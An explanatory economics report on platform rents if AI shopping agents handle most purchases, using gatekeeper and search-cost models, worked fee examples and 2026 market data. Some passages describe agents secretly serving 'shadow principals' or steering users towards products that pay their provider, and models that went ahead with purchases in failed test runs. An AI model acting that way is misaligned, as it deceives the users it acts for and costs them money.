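# Platform rents when AI agents handle most transactions

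## What a platform rent is, and where an AI agent enters a purchase

An AI agent is software that carries out a task on a person's instructions with little supervision. A shopping agent can search stores, compare offers, fill a basket and pay. The agent provider is the company that runs the agent and decides how it chooses. Since mid-2026 several large technology companies have offered such agents to the public, and shops, banks and marketplaces have had to decide whether to let them in. If agents came to handle most buying and selling, a company that controls access between buyers and sellers, such as an agent provider or a marketplace like Amazon, could charge heavily for it. Economists call the part of that charge above cost a rent. Competition might also push the charge down towards cost, leaving the gain with buyers and sellers.

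### Rent, profit and the reward for risk

Economic rent is income above what a supplier needs to keep providing a service at its current quality. If the supplier's income could fall by a dollar without changing the service, that dollar is rent.

Accounting profit differs from rent because company accounts do not subtract what the owners could have earned elsewhere. Suppose a marketplace collects $50 million in fees and spends $30 million on staff, computers and customer support. Its accounting profit is $20 million. If the owners have $120 million tied up in the business, and comparable investments yield 10%, they need $12 million of that profit to justify keeping their money there, and the remaining $8 million is rent.

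Cost recovery also has to be separated from rent. Software is expensive to build and often cheap to run, so a fee far above the cost of one more transaction may only be recovering the cost of building it. Agents are not especially cheap to run, either. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, cites an estimate by the consultancy EY in its *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026) that a single AI answer cost about 4 cents in 2023, while a complex task organised by an agent costs about $1.20 on average in 2026. If arranging a $100 purchase cost $1.20, a 1% fee would lose money. The estimate covers complex tasks in general, so it gives only a rough idea of what shopping through an agent costs.

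The reward for a risky investment is harder to classify. Suppose an agent costs $100 million to develop and has a one in four chance of succeeding. Investors break even on average only if success returns $400 million. Someone who looks only at the successful firm will see a gain of $300 million, but nobody would have built the agent without the prospect of that gain. Once the agent exists, the firm would keep it running for much less, so the income looks like rent under the dollar test. Economists call this income a quasi-rent, and it normally shrinks as rivals catch up. If it persists because the owner can keep rivals out, for instance by controlling a phone's operating system, it is a rent in the full sense. A regulator can remove a lasting rent without losing any service, but removing every quasi-rent may discourage the next attempt.

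### Why one side pays and the other does not

A two-sided platform is a business that brings two groups together, such as buyers and sellers, and sets a price for each. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole showed in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003) why the split between the two prices matters as well as their total. With payment cards, for example, many cardholders pay nothing per purchase, or even collect rewards, while the shop pays a fee. A shopper may abandon a card over a $2 charge, but a shop that earns $15 on the sale will usually pay the $2 if enough shoppers carry the card. Charging the shop instead of the shopper therefore keeps more people on the platform.

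Mark Armstrong (2006), in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, traced the imbalance in what platforms charge buyers and sellers to how much each group values the other's presence and how many platforms each group uses. A platform can profitably serve buyers below cost if sellers value their presence enough. The imbalance grows when each buyer uses a single platform and sellers must join every platform, a pattern called a competitive bottleneck.

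A platform can earn a rent even when buyers use it for free. To tell whether it does, one has to add up what it collects from buyers and sellers and compare the total with the cost of serving both. Buyers may also pay indirectly, if sellers recover their platform fees through higher prices.

The usual measure of the charge is the take rate, the share of a sale's value that an intermediary keeps in commissions, advertising and other fees. A high take rate does not establish that the intermediary earns a rent, because the fees may cover higher costs. For example, a marketplace that stores and ships goods will keep more of each sale than one that only lists them, but it also has to pay for storage and shipping.

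### One $100 purchase, step by step

Suppose a person asks an agent to find running shoes in a given size, for about $100, and have them delivered by Friday. The host platform is the shop or marketplace where the agent makes the purchase. At each step, some company could ask for money or say no.

| Step | What happens | Who could charge | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user states size, budget and deadline | Agent provider, through a subscription | Owner of the phone system or messaging app through which the user reaches the agent |
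| Search | The agent reads catalogues and reviews | Search engines and websites, per query or visit | Websites that block automated visitors |
| Ranking | The agent cuts the offers down to a few, or to one | Agent provider, for advertising or placement | Agent provider, by leaving a shop out |
| Entry | The agent opens the shop or the user's account and fills the basket | Host platform, through a seller's commission or an access fee | Host platform |
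| Payment | The agent pays by card or digital wallet | Bank, card network or wallet company | Bank or wallet company |
| Delivery and returns | A carrier brings the shoes; the user or agent reports any problem | Carrier, or a host platform that runs the warehouse | Shop, by rejecting a claim over an agent's mistake |

Most agent providers offer a basic version of the instruction step for free and sell fuller versions, which the Autorité de la concurrence found can cost individuals up to about $100 a month. The search step can already cost money too. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economic analysis of AI agents by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, cites a tool from the internet company Cloudflare that lets website owners charge automated visitors for reading their pages. Many pages are also hard for an agent to use. The French authority repeats a figure from the software company Mirakl that fewer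 than 1% of web pages in France would allow an agent to recommend a product reliably, though Mirakl sells a remedy for the problem.

Ranking gives the agent provider influence over which shop gets the sale, and providers differ on whether to sell it. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. Perplexity abandoned its own tests for fear of losing users' trust, and Anthropic said it would keep its assistant Claude free of advertising. Meta promised to keep conversations with its agent Muse away from advertising (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). Muse is free to use, but Meta hopes transaction fees will offset its running costs (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*).

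Refusals are most visible when an agent tries to gain access to a shop. The firm Human Forward tried 200 websites and found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands did not let an AI assistant complete a purchase, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国AI代理购物迎来“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays findings from The Next Web. Amazon has blocked Muse. A shop that wants agents can adopt a shared protocol, a set of rules for exchanging catalogue, basket and payment data. Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol, and OpenAI developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol with the payment company Stripe. Shops must apply to take part in the OpenAI programme and send it their catalogues, so OpenAI, as the agent provider, can turn a shop away.

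The same news report gives examples from the end of the purchase. The bank JPMorgan bars outside agents from acting for its customers, while American Express plans to cover mistaken charges by eligible registered agents. In its terms, Best Buy disclaims responsibility for a digital agent's errors. In one case, Muse failed to buy windscreen wipers from the car-parts chain AutoZone, waited 17 hours, and then suggested that the user personally order them from Amazon.

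Suppose that, out of the $100, the marketplace keeps $12, the payment companies $3 and the agent provider $4. The seller receives $81, and the combined take rate is 19%. If the marketplace needs $8 to keep up its service, including a normal return for its owners, its rent is $4. If the agent provider needs $1.50, its rent is $2.50. If the agent provider's $4 is added to what the marketplace charged before agents arrived, sellers or buyers pay more. If it comes out of that amount, the two companies split the existing charge.

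### A platform agent and a user's own agent

The $100 purchase changes if the marketplace supplies the agent, as Amazon does with Rufus, the shopping assistant in its own store. With such a platform agent, one company controls both the ranking and entry steps. It has no reason to block its own software and little reason to mention cheaper shoes elsewhere. Users who have their own agent choose its provider and can take it to any platform that admits it.

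Shahidi and colleagues call an agent supplied by the platform a "bowling-shoe" agent and one supplied by the user a "bring-your-own" agent. LaMontagne explains the comparison in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*: a bowling alley lends out shoes that suit its own lanes and need no preparation. A platform agent can draw on the host's data and tools, so it may do the job better there, but it may also steer the user towards options that pay the intermediary more. A user's own agent can carry one set of preferences across many shops and compare the shops, but a host platform may slow it down, withhold data or lock it out. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, treat the choice as a trade-off for the user.

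Few people will build an agent themselves, so a "user's own" agent still belongs to a company with commercial interests, as Muse belongs to Meta. Whether an agent counts as the user's own or the platform's also depends on where it is working. Google's Gemini would be a user's own agent in an independent shoe shop, but a platform agent if it completed the sale on a Google shopping service. Peyman Shahidi told LaMontagne that the technology could support a world of either kind of agent, and that the outcome would depend on what access companies allow and what access regulators protect.

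### How much agents buy at present

In a July 2026 opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence put agents' share of traffic to shopping sites in France below 5%. *AI agents*, its English summary of the opinion, gives 20% to 25% as the possible level by 2030. The full opinion attributes that forecast to some respondents to a public consultation, which drew around 40 contributions, so it is closer to an industry expectation than to a modelled estimate. The forecast also covers visits rather than purchases, so a person who follows a link from a chatbot and then pays in the ordinary way counts as agent traffic. In July the authority found no service in France that would complete a purchase for the public. By comparison, direct visits made up about 48% of traffic to shopping sites in the first half of 2024, and unpaid search results about 39%. Even at the level forecast for 2030, agents would not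 account for most visits, let alone most sales.

Americans have had more personal agents to choose from. Meta released Muse on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI followed on September 30 with its always-on agents, Dots (PYMNTS, *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked*, 2026). *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the other companies that have released personal agents since mid-2026. Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store and passed 10 million users about six weeks after its launch in the United States and Canada. Around a quarter of those users shop with it.

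The late-November sales were the first large test of these products. AI services sent 91% more traffic to US retail sites on Cyber Monday than a year earlier, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). But agents completed few purchases. 凤凰网科技 puts their share of e-commerce worldwide at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of value. Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Landymore compares this with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe processed over the same days in 2025, a ratio of 0.05%.

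Agent orders are growing fast from this tiny base. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports 197 times as many agent orders as in the previous peak season. The worldwide shares imply that an agent's purchase is about half as large as the average one, but Forter found that agent purchases averaged $218 and direct purchases $98. The difference may be because Forter's data cover only sales by merchants in its own network.

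People use AI to browse more than to buy, partly because they are reluctant to let it handle payment. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of adults had used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. This caution is partly justified. When Visa set 22 AI models 15 shopping tasks, 42.8% of the runs failed, and in more than half of the failures the model still decided on a purchase. Better models should reduce such errors, but will not by themselves give agents access to shops that block them.

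The argument about rents therefore assumes that agents handle "most transactions", which is not true in 2026. Those transactions would have to include not just retail but also hiring, insurance, travel and business purchasing, where the host platform might be a job board, a comparison site, a booking service or a supplier's ordering system.

Predictions differ on which of these markets agents will enter first. Some companies told the French authority that people would begin by delegating cheap, routine purchases and purchases in certain sectors, such as travel. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to spread first where people already hire human intermediaries, as in job search and property, because the stakes are high and comparison takes effort. The order affects the size of any rent. Human intermediaries often charge a percentage of the deal. If agent providers did the same, and their computing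 costs rose more slowly than the value of the transaction, they would earn the most above cost on the largest deals.

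## The case that agent providers will become the new gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a firm that others must go through to reach a large group of customers. No agent provider is one yet, since agents complete well under 1% of online purchases. But some researchers and campaigners expect a few providers to become gatekeepers as people leave more of their shopping to agents, and to gain more power over sellers than Amazon or Google has today. Their case combines a prediction about who will control the agents with an older economic argument about what a gatekeeper can charge.

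### Why a few companies may control most agents

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes intermediaries that represent one party, as a lawyer does, from those that go back and forth between two, as a matchmaker does. It argues that today's large platforms are go-betweens that serve their own interests and also decide what the two parties may do. eBay, for example, prohibits its users from swapping contact details and looks for attempts to do so. The paper predicts that agents run by such companies will take on the same role and extract additional rent from the transactions they handle.

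Kapoor and colleagues expect today's narrow agents to merge into a single "digital concierge" that deals with most online services for the user. At present, a buyer can get around a platform's ranking by researching products independently, and an Airbnb guest can arrange a second visit directly with the owner. People who leave such tasks to an agent will do less research themselves. The company behind the agent could then favour its own products, or those of sellers who buy advertising or share revenue with it. The agent would also learn about its user over years, so any replacement would be worse at first.

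The paper gives several reasons why platform companies are likely to run the most popular agents. They already have users and data on how those users work. They have spent billions on AI models and want a return. They also fear that somebody else's agent will take their revenue, and they can buy or undercut small rivals. Newer AI companies such as OpenAI and xAI have a similar motive, because they hope to become platforms themselves. Kapoor and colleagues therefore use "platform agent" for any agent run by an established or aspiring platform company, which would include Meta's Muse even when it shops at an independent store. Their alternative is an "agent advocate", which acts only for its user and could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

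*Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, a campaign group, also predicts that existing giants will have the advantage. Colville, who presents its argument, counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around the two companies' assistants, many of which steer users towards the company's own services. A start-up that offers only an agent has no such route to users. A dominant provider could charge merchants excessive commissions and put partners and advertisers first, so that sellers would have to pay to be considered at all. It could also use personal data to help set each buyer's price. Colville accepts that these risks are lower where users can easily change agent, because a provider that treats them badly will lose them.

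However, buyers may not notice bad treatment. In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For*, Sally Hubbard asks how someone buying an airline ticket could know the agent had found the best deal, rather than charging more and taking a cut. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another who cannot fully observe or control it. An AI agent may have "shadow principals" besides its user, such as its provider, the developer of its model or an advertiser. Users may believe their agents take orders only from them.

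Stocker and Lehr also suggest that the shadow principals' money could come from advertising budgets. Advertisers fund much of the web because people look at it. If agents read the pages instead, advertisers may move their budgets to the companies that develop the agents and try to influence what the agents choose. This is a reason to expect steering, but not evidence of how much occurs. They add that agents could help buyers find bargains and switch between platforms, and they consider the overall outcome impossible to forecast reliably.

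### What a seller would pay to stay in

How much an agent provider could charge a seller depends on what the seller would lose by refusing to pay. Suppose a shoe shop earns $30 on a $100 pair before any fee to an agent provider. Of every 100 users whose agent would buy the shoes there, 40 would still buy from the shop if it weren't listed with the agent, for instance by typing in its address. If the shop lists and pays a fee *f* on each sale, it earns 100 × (30 − *f*) dollars. If it refuses, it makes 40 sales and earns $1,200. The shop therefore earns at least as much by listing as long as the fee is no more than $18.

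At that fee the provider collects $1,800, which is what the shop earns before fees on the 60 customers it would otherwise have missed. The shop keeps $1,200, the same as it would earn without the agent. The $1,800 includes $18 for each of the 40 customers who would have come anyway.

The highest fee a shop would accept is its earnings per sale multiplied by the share of the agent's users who would not find the shop another way.

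| Users who would find the shop anyway | Highest fee on a $100 sale | What the shop keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $6 | $24 |
| 60% | $12 | $18 |
| 40% | $18 | $12 |
| 20% | $24 | $6 |
| 5% | $28.50 | $1.50 |
| None | $30 | Nothing |

The argument depends on how much trade goes through agents. While people still visit shops and search engines themselves, a shop can refuse an agent and keep many of its customers. If people stop visiting directly, a shop that refuses would lose nearly all of them. The provider could then raise its fee from $6 to $28.50 without improving its service or spending more, and the increase would be rent.

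An agent with few users also can't charge as high a fee if shops have to spend money to connect to it. Suppose the connection costs the shoe shop $6,000 a year. With 1,000 buyers a year, that is $6 a sale, and the highest fee the agent can charge falls from $18 to $12. With 100,000 buyers, the connection costs 6 cents a sale.

The calculation assumes that each buyer relies on one agent, which economists call single-homing, so it describes a competitive bottleneck of the kind Armstrong modelled. A second agent lowers the fee for reaching the first agent's users only if some of them use both, which is called multi-homing. Suppose half of the 60 users who depend on the first agent also consult a second one, through which the shop pays $5 a sale. If the shop leaves the first agent, it still makes 40 direct sales and 30 through the second, and earns $1,950. The first agent can then charge at most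 $10.50.

Shops might do better if they all refused to list with an agent, since users would leave an agent that couldn't buy them anything. But each shop gains by listing while its rivals stay out. A famous brand or a marketplace the size of Amazon can more easily refuse alone, because more of its customers would come to it directly.

Actual fees would probably stay below the ceiling. Agent providers do not know every shop's costs, and a single fee would drive out sellers with thin margins. A shop that earns $10 on a $100 sale, and would keep the same 40% of its customers if it left, would leave at any fee above $6. A provider could charge different rates for different kinds of goods, or auction the top recommendation, to get closer to the most each seller would pay.

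### Baye and Morgan's information gatekeeper

Early price comparison sites raised a similar question about what one company would charge if everybody used it to find the lowest price. *Information Gatekeepers on the Internet and the Competitiveness of Homogeneous Product Markets* (Baye and Morgan, 2001) answered it with a model that the course slides *Search & Competition II* (Noyes and Saunders, 2004) explain in plain terms. In the model, several towns each have one shop, and all the shops sell the same product. Travel between towns costs too much to be worthwhile, so each shop charges its local customers the monopoly price.

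A gatekeeper then opens a website on which any shop can advertise to buyers in every town. The gatekeeper may charge shops for listing and buyers for access. Buyers with access look at the site first and buy at the lowest price listed. If there are no listings, they go to their local shop.

The gatekeeper earns most by making access cheap enough for every buyer to join and charging shops more than would be best for society. Each additional buyer makes a listing more valuable, but additional shops eventually make it less valuable. If every shop listed, they would undercut one another until the price equalled cost, leaving them no profit from which to pay the gatekeeper. A high listing fee keeps some shops away at any given time, which preserves profit for the gatekeeper to share.

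Prices continue to differ between shops because no shop knows which rivals will list. A low price wins more often but earns less on each sale, and a rival could undercut any price it could predict. Shops therefore vary their prices and whether they list. Listed prices always stay above cost because shops also have to recover the listing fee. Shops that do not list charge the monopoly price.

A numerical example shows how much of the gain reaches buyers. Baye and Morgan (2004), in *Brand and Price Advertising in Online Markets*, give formulas for a version in which every buyer wants one unit and access to the site is free. With *N* shops, a unit cost of *m*, a highest acceptable price of *v* and a listing fee of *φ* per buyer in the market, each shop lists with probability

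1 − [*φN* / ((*N* − 1)(*v* − *m*))]^(1/(*N* − 1))

if no buyer is loyal to a particular shop. Take three shops, 100 buyers, a cost of $70 and a highest acceptable price of $100. A listing fee of $500 is $5 per buyer, so the probability is 1 − √(7.5/30), or one half. The lowest price that any shop will list is $77.50. Without the site, the shops would earn $3,000 between them, and the table shows how different fees divide that sum.

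| Listing fee | Chance that a shop lists | Gatekeeper's revenue | Shops' profit after fees | Buyers' savings | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No site | – | – | $3,000 | $0 | $100 |
| $0 | 100% | $0 | $0 | $3,000 | $70 |
| $500 | 50% | $750 | $750 | $1,500 | $85 |
| $889 | 33% | $889 | $1,333 | $778 | $92.22 |
| $1,280 | 20% | $768 | $1,920 | $312 | $96.88 |

The gatekeeper's revenue peaks at a fee of about $889. At that fee, buyers get roughly a quarter of the $3,000 and pay an average of $22 above cost. Once the site exists, a higher fee also leaves the shops with more profit, because they face fewer rivals. Buyers are still better off than without the site. In the 2001 model, however, the gatekeeper may open the site even if the total gain to society doesn't cover the cost of running it.

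An AI agent's provider could collect more than this, because the agent completes the purchase and the provider can charge for each sale. In the same example, suppose the provider replaces the listing fee with a $25 commission. All three shops can now list, since they pay only when they sell. They compete the price down to $95, which is the $70 cost plus the commission. The provider collects $2,500 and no longer needs to exclude any shop. This works only if buyers don't go directly to a shop, which could profitably sell to them for less than $95.

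Data from the comparison site Shopper.com fit the model's main prediction. Baye and Morgan found that the range of prices for the same electronic product stayed at 35% to 40% for four years, although the products cost about $500 on average and buyers could see all listed offers together. The United States had nearly 10,000 consumer electronics stores, but fewer than 30 firms offered the average product. The data do not prove that listing fees caused either result, because buyers may have trusted some shops more than others and many stores may have had no interest in selling online.

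The 2004 paper allows for such trust. In that version, shops advertise their brands to win loyal customers, who buy from their preferred shop whatever its rivals charge. This reduces traffic to the gatekeeper's site and narrows the range of prices, which makes the price list less useful. If 40 of the 100 buyers in the example were loyal, the gatekeeper's best fee would fall from $889 to $533, and its revenue would fall by the same amount. Loyalty protects sellers much as direct visits did in the shoe shop example.

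Noyes and Saunders questioned whether real shoppers always turn to one site first and always buy at the lowest price. A provider can design an agent to do both every time, so the model may describe shopping by agents better than shopping by people.

### Where the money goes if agents compete for users

High seller fees would make each user valuable, so rival providers would spend money to win them. Suppose a user's agent makes 20 purchases a year and its provider keeps $18 from each, or $360 in total. Computing would cost $24 at $1.20 a purchase, the rough French estimate for a complex task. A rival would be willing to spend up to $336 a year, less its other costs, to attract this user. If competition is strong enough, the providers end up with no rent even though sellers still pay $18 a sale.

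Providers could pass the money on to users by making the agent free, improving the model, giving cash back or insuring users against the agent's mistakes. But some of it would not reach them. Providers might spend it on advertising, or pay phone makers to install their agent as the default. Users may also value an extra $100 of computing at less than $100.

Competition for users gives providers little reason to lower seller fees. A provider that cuts its fee earns less on every sale and gains no users unless shops pass the saving on to that agent's users in particular. A provider that keeps its fee high can spend the income on making its agent more attractive. Providers would have more reason to cut fees if shops could charge $100 through a low-fee agent and $112 through a high-fee one, because users would see the difference. A price-parity rule, which forbids sellers to charge less elsewhere,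 would prevent this.

If the shop charges everyone the same price, people who do not use agents may help pay for those who do. Suppose agents bring in 60 of a shop's 100 sales and cost it $18 per sale, or $1,080 in total. To recover this, the shop has to raise its price by $10.80 for all 100 buyers. If competition returns the full $18 to agent users, each of them gains a net $7.20, while each of the 40 direct buyers loses $10.80.

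More gatekeepers do not necessarily help buyers. *Competing Gatekeepers* (Lin, 2007) extends Baye and Morgan's model to several comparison sites and finds an equilibrium in which all the sites charge the same advertising fee and each shop lists on all of them or none. Adding sites may reduce both their joint profits and social welfare. If every consumer subscribes to only one site, the market comes to resemble one without comparison sites as the number of sites grows.

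Agents can affect prices even apart from fees. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants* (2026) cites theoretical work in which easier search can help buyers even after sellers respond. But Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) found in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* that a faithful agent can raise prices. In their model, shoppers who compare products themselves may pay too little attention to quality, which holds down the price of better products. An agent gives quality its full weight, so the makers of those products can sometimes charge more. The model doesn't cover how commissions are set, so any increase in fees would be a separate effect.

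A provider might also compete by charging its users and taking no money from sellers. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to support agents that serve only their users, but they concede that the companies behind such agents would face the same profit incentives and might later serve other interests. They also admit that many people may prefer a platform company's agent because it is more convenient.

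### Conditions for high fees and lasting rents

For agent providers to charge sellers far more than their services cost, several things must be true:

- **Few of an agent's users would reach the seller by another route.** While agents handle so few purchases, most shops can probably refuse them cheaply. Shops without a known brand would lose this protection first.
- **Most users rely on one agent.** Free agents make it easy to try several, but using them all for every purchase would defeat the purpose of delegating.
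- **Shops and marketplaces let the agents in.** *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI*, a report on the European Union's Digital Markets Act, treats agents that become gatekeepers as the more distant risk. The more immediate one is that established companies will shut independent agents out. Kapoor and colleagues also recognise that sellers may obstruct agents by technical or legal means.
- **Buyers and sellers cannot easily avoid the fee.** A shop that puts a discount code for its own website in the parcel may win the next order directly, unless the buyer leaves that order to the agent too.

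Under these conditions, providers could charge sellers high fees, but they would keep the money as rent only if rivals could not compete it away. The Autorité de la concurrence found that entering the market for agents is easier than entering the market for training AI models. Growing is harder, because a company has to reach users, obtain data, make its agent work with other services and pay for computing. The expectation that a leader will win can also deter rivals. Bruegel (2026), a European think tank, argues that new companies will not invest in AI services in the United States if Google captures the market there, or if there is still a significant risk that it will.

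Agents such as Muse may be free because competition is already returning future fees to users, or because their providers hope to attract users now and charge sellers later, once rivals have given up.

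## The case that agents will compete platform rents away

Agents could also weaken gatekeepers. A marketplace can charge more than its service costs partly because buyers find it tiring to look elsewhere. Some economists expect agents, which don't tire, to compare so many sellers and marketplaces that none of them can charge much above cost. This would happen only if agents were free to deal with any seller.

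### What the optimists expect

Shahidi and colleagues start from transaction costs, the expense of finding someone to trade with, agreeing terms and checking that they keep the bargain. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs help determine what firms do themselves and what they buy from others. Agents could do much of this work cheaply. For example, an agent could negotiate with many landlords at once, and start more than a year before the user needs the property.

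According to the paper, agents should reduce rents most clearly where firms profit from customers' mistakes. For example, many people choose phone contracts that do not suit how they use their phones, and an agent could pick a better one. The paper also argues that agent providers may be unable to charge as much as human brokers, because good brokers are scarce while a company can copy software at almost no cost. But if an agent gets better results by using more computing, its price could still rise with the size of the deal.

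*The Agentic Economy*, by Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025), applies similar reasoning to platforms. In its scenario, every consumer has an assistant agent, every business has a service agent, and the two communicate in ordinary language. At present, someone may stay with a tax adviser because explaining their finances to a new one is a chore, but an assistant agent could pass on the details. Amazon and Expedia reduce such effort by making buyers and sellers follow the same formats and rules, but agents may not need them.

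According to the paper, intermediaries will probably survive because people may still want trusted suggestions, insurance and help with disputes. But if customers could switch easily, companies offering these services would compete harder and keep less profit.

Whether agents compete platform rents away depends largely on which businesses they may contact. In what the paper calls a "web of agents", any agent could deal with any other, much as any browser can open any website. In an "agentic walled garden", a company might offer a free assistant that deals only with businesses the company admits. Meta gave businesses free service agents in March 2025, but only users of its own platforms could reach them. Rothschild warns in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that platforms could keep their market power by restricting communication between agents, even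 if the technology made that communication nearly free.

Andrey Fradkin, one of Shahidi's co-authors, and Alex Imas want users to have a right to bring their own agents to platforms. *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026) lists their conditions. The agent must work through the user's own browser and login, act only on the user's instructions, identify itself as an AI agent, and collect no more data than the transaction requires. People can already hire a personal shopper, so the proposal would extend an existing freedom to software. Rinehart objects that a human shopper is slow, while many copies of an agent can run at once. He also thinks it is too early to make companies admit agents, because technical standards have not settled.

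### How a one-dollar visit can double the price

The optimists' argument rests mainly on search costs (the time, effort or money a buyer spends to learn another price). *A Model of Price Adjustment* (Diamond, 1971) showed that these costs can keep prices high even in a market with many sellers.

Suppose ten shops sell the same product. Each unit costs a shop $10, and each buyer values it at $20. Buyers learn a shop's price only when they visit. Their first visit is free, but each further visit takes time and effort they value at $1.

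If all ten shops charge $15, one of them can raise its price to $15.90. A buyer who is already there would have to spend $1 to save 90 cents elsewhere, so the buyer stays. The other shops have the same reason to raise their prices. Once all of them charge $15.90, each can raise its price a little more, and so on until the price reaches $20, the most any buyer will pay.

No shop gains by cutting its price below $20. Buyers don't learn of the cut until they arrive, so it attracts nobody, and the shop earns less from people who would have bought anyway. The ten shops therefore charge what a monopolist would, without any agreement.

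If a visit costs only one cent, each price increase is smaller, but prices still rise to $15. As Whitmeyer (2020) puts it, an arbitrarily small search cost is enough to make the firms behave like monopolists. But if comparison is free and every buyer sees all ten prices, a shop charging $14.99 takes every customer from shops charging $15. The other shops have to match or undercut it, and the price falls to $10.

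Diamond recognised that his result depended on strong assumptions. If a shop's past prices affected how many people visited it, he expected the price to settle below the monopoly level but above the competitive one. Agents could create this effect by remembering what each shop charged.

### When only some buyers compare

For years to come, some people will use agents and others will not. Stahl (1989), in *Oligopolistic Pricing with Sequential Consumer Search*, modelled a market where some buyers compare every price for free while the rest must spend time or money to search. As the share of buyers who compare every price rises, prices fall smoothly from the monopoly level towards sellers' costs.

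Shops in this model have two conflicting aims. A low price may win all the buyers who compare, while a high price earns more from those who don't. Each shop therefore varies its price unpredictably, as in Baye and Morgan's model. The highest price, *p*, is either $20 or the price at which another visit would save a buyer $1 on average, whichever is lower. A shop charging *p* sells only to its tenth of the buyers who do not compare. Every other price it uses must earn the same profit, or it would stop using that price. If a share *μ* of buyers compare, the average amount paid above cost is therefore:

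(1 − *μ*) × (*p* − $10)

Applying the formulas given by Ellison, in *Consumer Search*, a set of MIT lecture slides, to the ten shops produces these prices:

| Share of buyers who compare | Average price they pay | Average price others pay | Average over all buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 10% | $16.58 | $19.27 | $19.00 |
| 25% | $13.00 | $16.13 | $15.35 |
| 50% | $11.00 | $13.51 | $12.25 |
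| 90% | $10.11 | $11.62 | $10.26 |
| All | $10.00 | – | $10.00 |

People without agents would gain too, because shops cut prices to attract the agents. At today's level of use the effect would be very small, because even when 10% of buyers compare prices, the average price falls by a dollar.

Adding shops can raise the average price. If half the buyers compare prices and the number of shops rises from ten to a hundred, the average price rises from $12.25 to $15. Each shop is now so unlikely to be the cheapest that it focuses on buyers who do not compare. Those buyers pay about $19.55, while those who compare pay about $10.45.

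Sellers also keep some pricing power when their products differ. In Ellison's model of two shops, buyers' tastes for each product vary by up to *t* dollars, and a second visit costs *s* dollars. The price is the unit cost plus *t* / (2 − √(2*s*/*t*)). With a unit cost of $10, a taste range of $4 and a visit cost of $1, the price is $13.09. If search is free, the price falls only to $12, because some buyers still prefer one product enough to pay extra for it.

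### From shop prices to platform fees

To remove a platform's rent, agents have to compare different ways of buying the same product, because lower shop profits alone do not remove it.

In the earlier $100 shoe purchase, the marketplace kept $12 but needed only $8 to maintain its service. Suppose the seller could offer the same pair on its own website for $88. A person who always opens the marketplace's app may never see that price, but an agent could check both sites. The marketplace would then keep the sale only if its delivery, returns and fraud protection were worth the extra $12 to the buyer. A rival marketplace could also offer the same service for $8, which would remove the $4 rent. But a marketplace could prevent the $88 offer with a price-parity rule, or refuse to admit the agent.

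Agents could also reduce platforms' advertising income. Sellers pay for sponsored listings because people tend to click on products near the top of a page. Suppose 1,000 people search for running shoes, and a sponsored listing raises one seller's sales from 20 pairs to 50. If the seller earns $30 a pair, the listing is worth up to $900. If agents that ignore sponsored positions carry out 600 of those searches, the listing's value falls to $360. The platform loses up to $540 even if its commission stays the same.

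An agent can examine thousands of options without favouring those at the top of the page. PPC Land's *Why your AI agent can't book flights yet* reports that Imas and Fradkin see this as a reason for platforms to resist independent agents. Shahidi and colleagues claim more narrowly that agents would resist advertising that carries no useful information, so an advertisement for a real discount could still work.

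Platforms could replace some of the lost income through subscriptions or higher commissions. Paid ranking may also return in another form, which Rothschild and colleagues think is "very likely" wherever a strong central intermediary matches users' agents with businesses. In an open web of agents, they expect reliable customer feedback to become more valuable than attention, so businesses might offer lower prices or better service to early users whose reviews would bring in others.

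### Why easier search may not lower prices

Sellers can make their prices harder to compare. For example, a shop might advertise shoes at $79 and then add $18 for delivery and a charge for returns. Shahidi and colleagues expect more of this as agents improve, and cite a 2009 study of internet retailing by Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison.

In his slides, Glenn Ellison describes a model by Wilson in which a shop can gain by making only its own price hard to find, even though buyers could go elsewhere. If one of two shops becomes slightly harder to check, more buyers visit the other shop first. That shop can then raise its price, which lets the harder-to-check shop raise its own. In another theory, by Ellison and Wolitzky, buyers who have already wasted time at one shop are less willing to visit a second. An agent would not get impatient, so wasting its time should work less well. Hidden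 charges could still mislead an agent that doesn't follow the purchase to the final page.

When requests take little effort to send, they can also overwhelm the people who have to answer them. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, where AI lets people send so many tailored letters that employers struggle to find the right candidate. If every agent asked every caterer in a city for a quote, caterers might start charging for quotes, which would bring back the search cost that agents were supposed to remove.

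Sellers will have software too. Hadfield and Koh (2025) accept in *An Economy of AI Agents* that agents' lower search costs can intensify competition, but they also review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, which began to use algorithmic pricing in 2017. A shop gains few customers by cutting prices if its rivals immediately match every cut.

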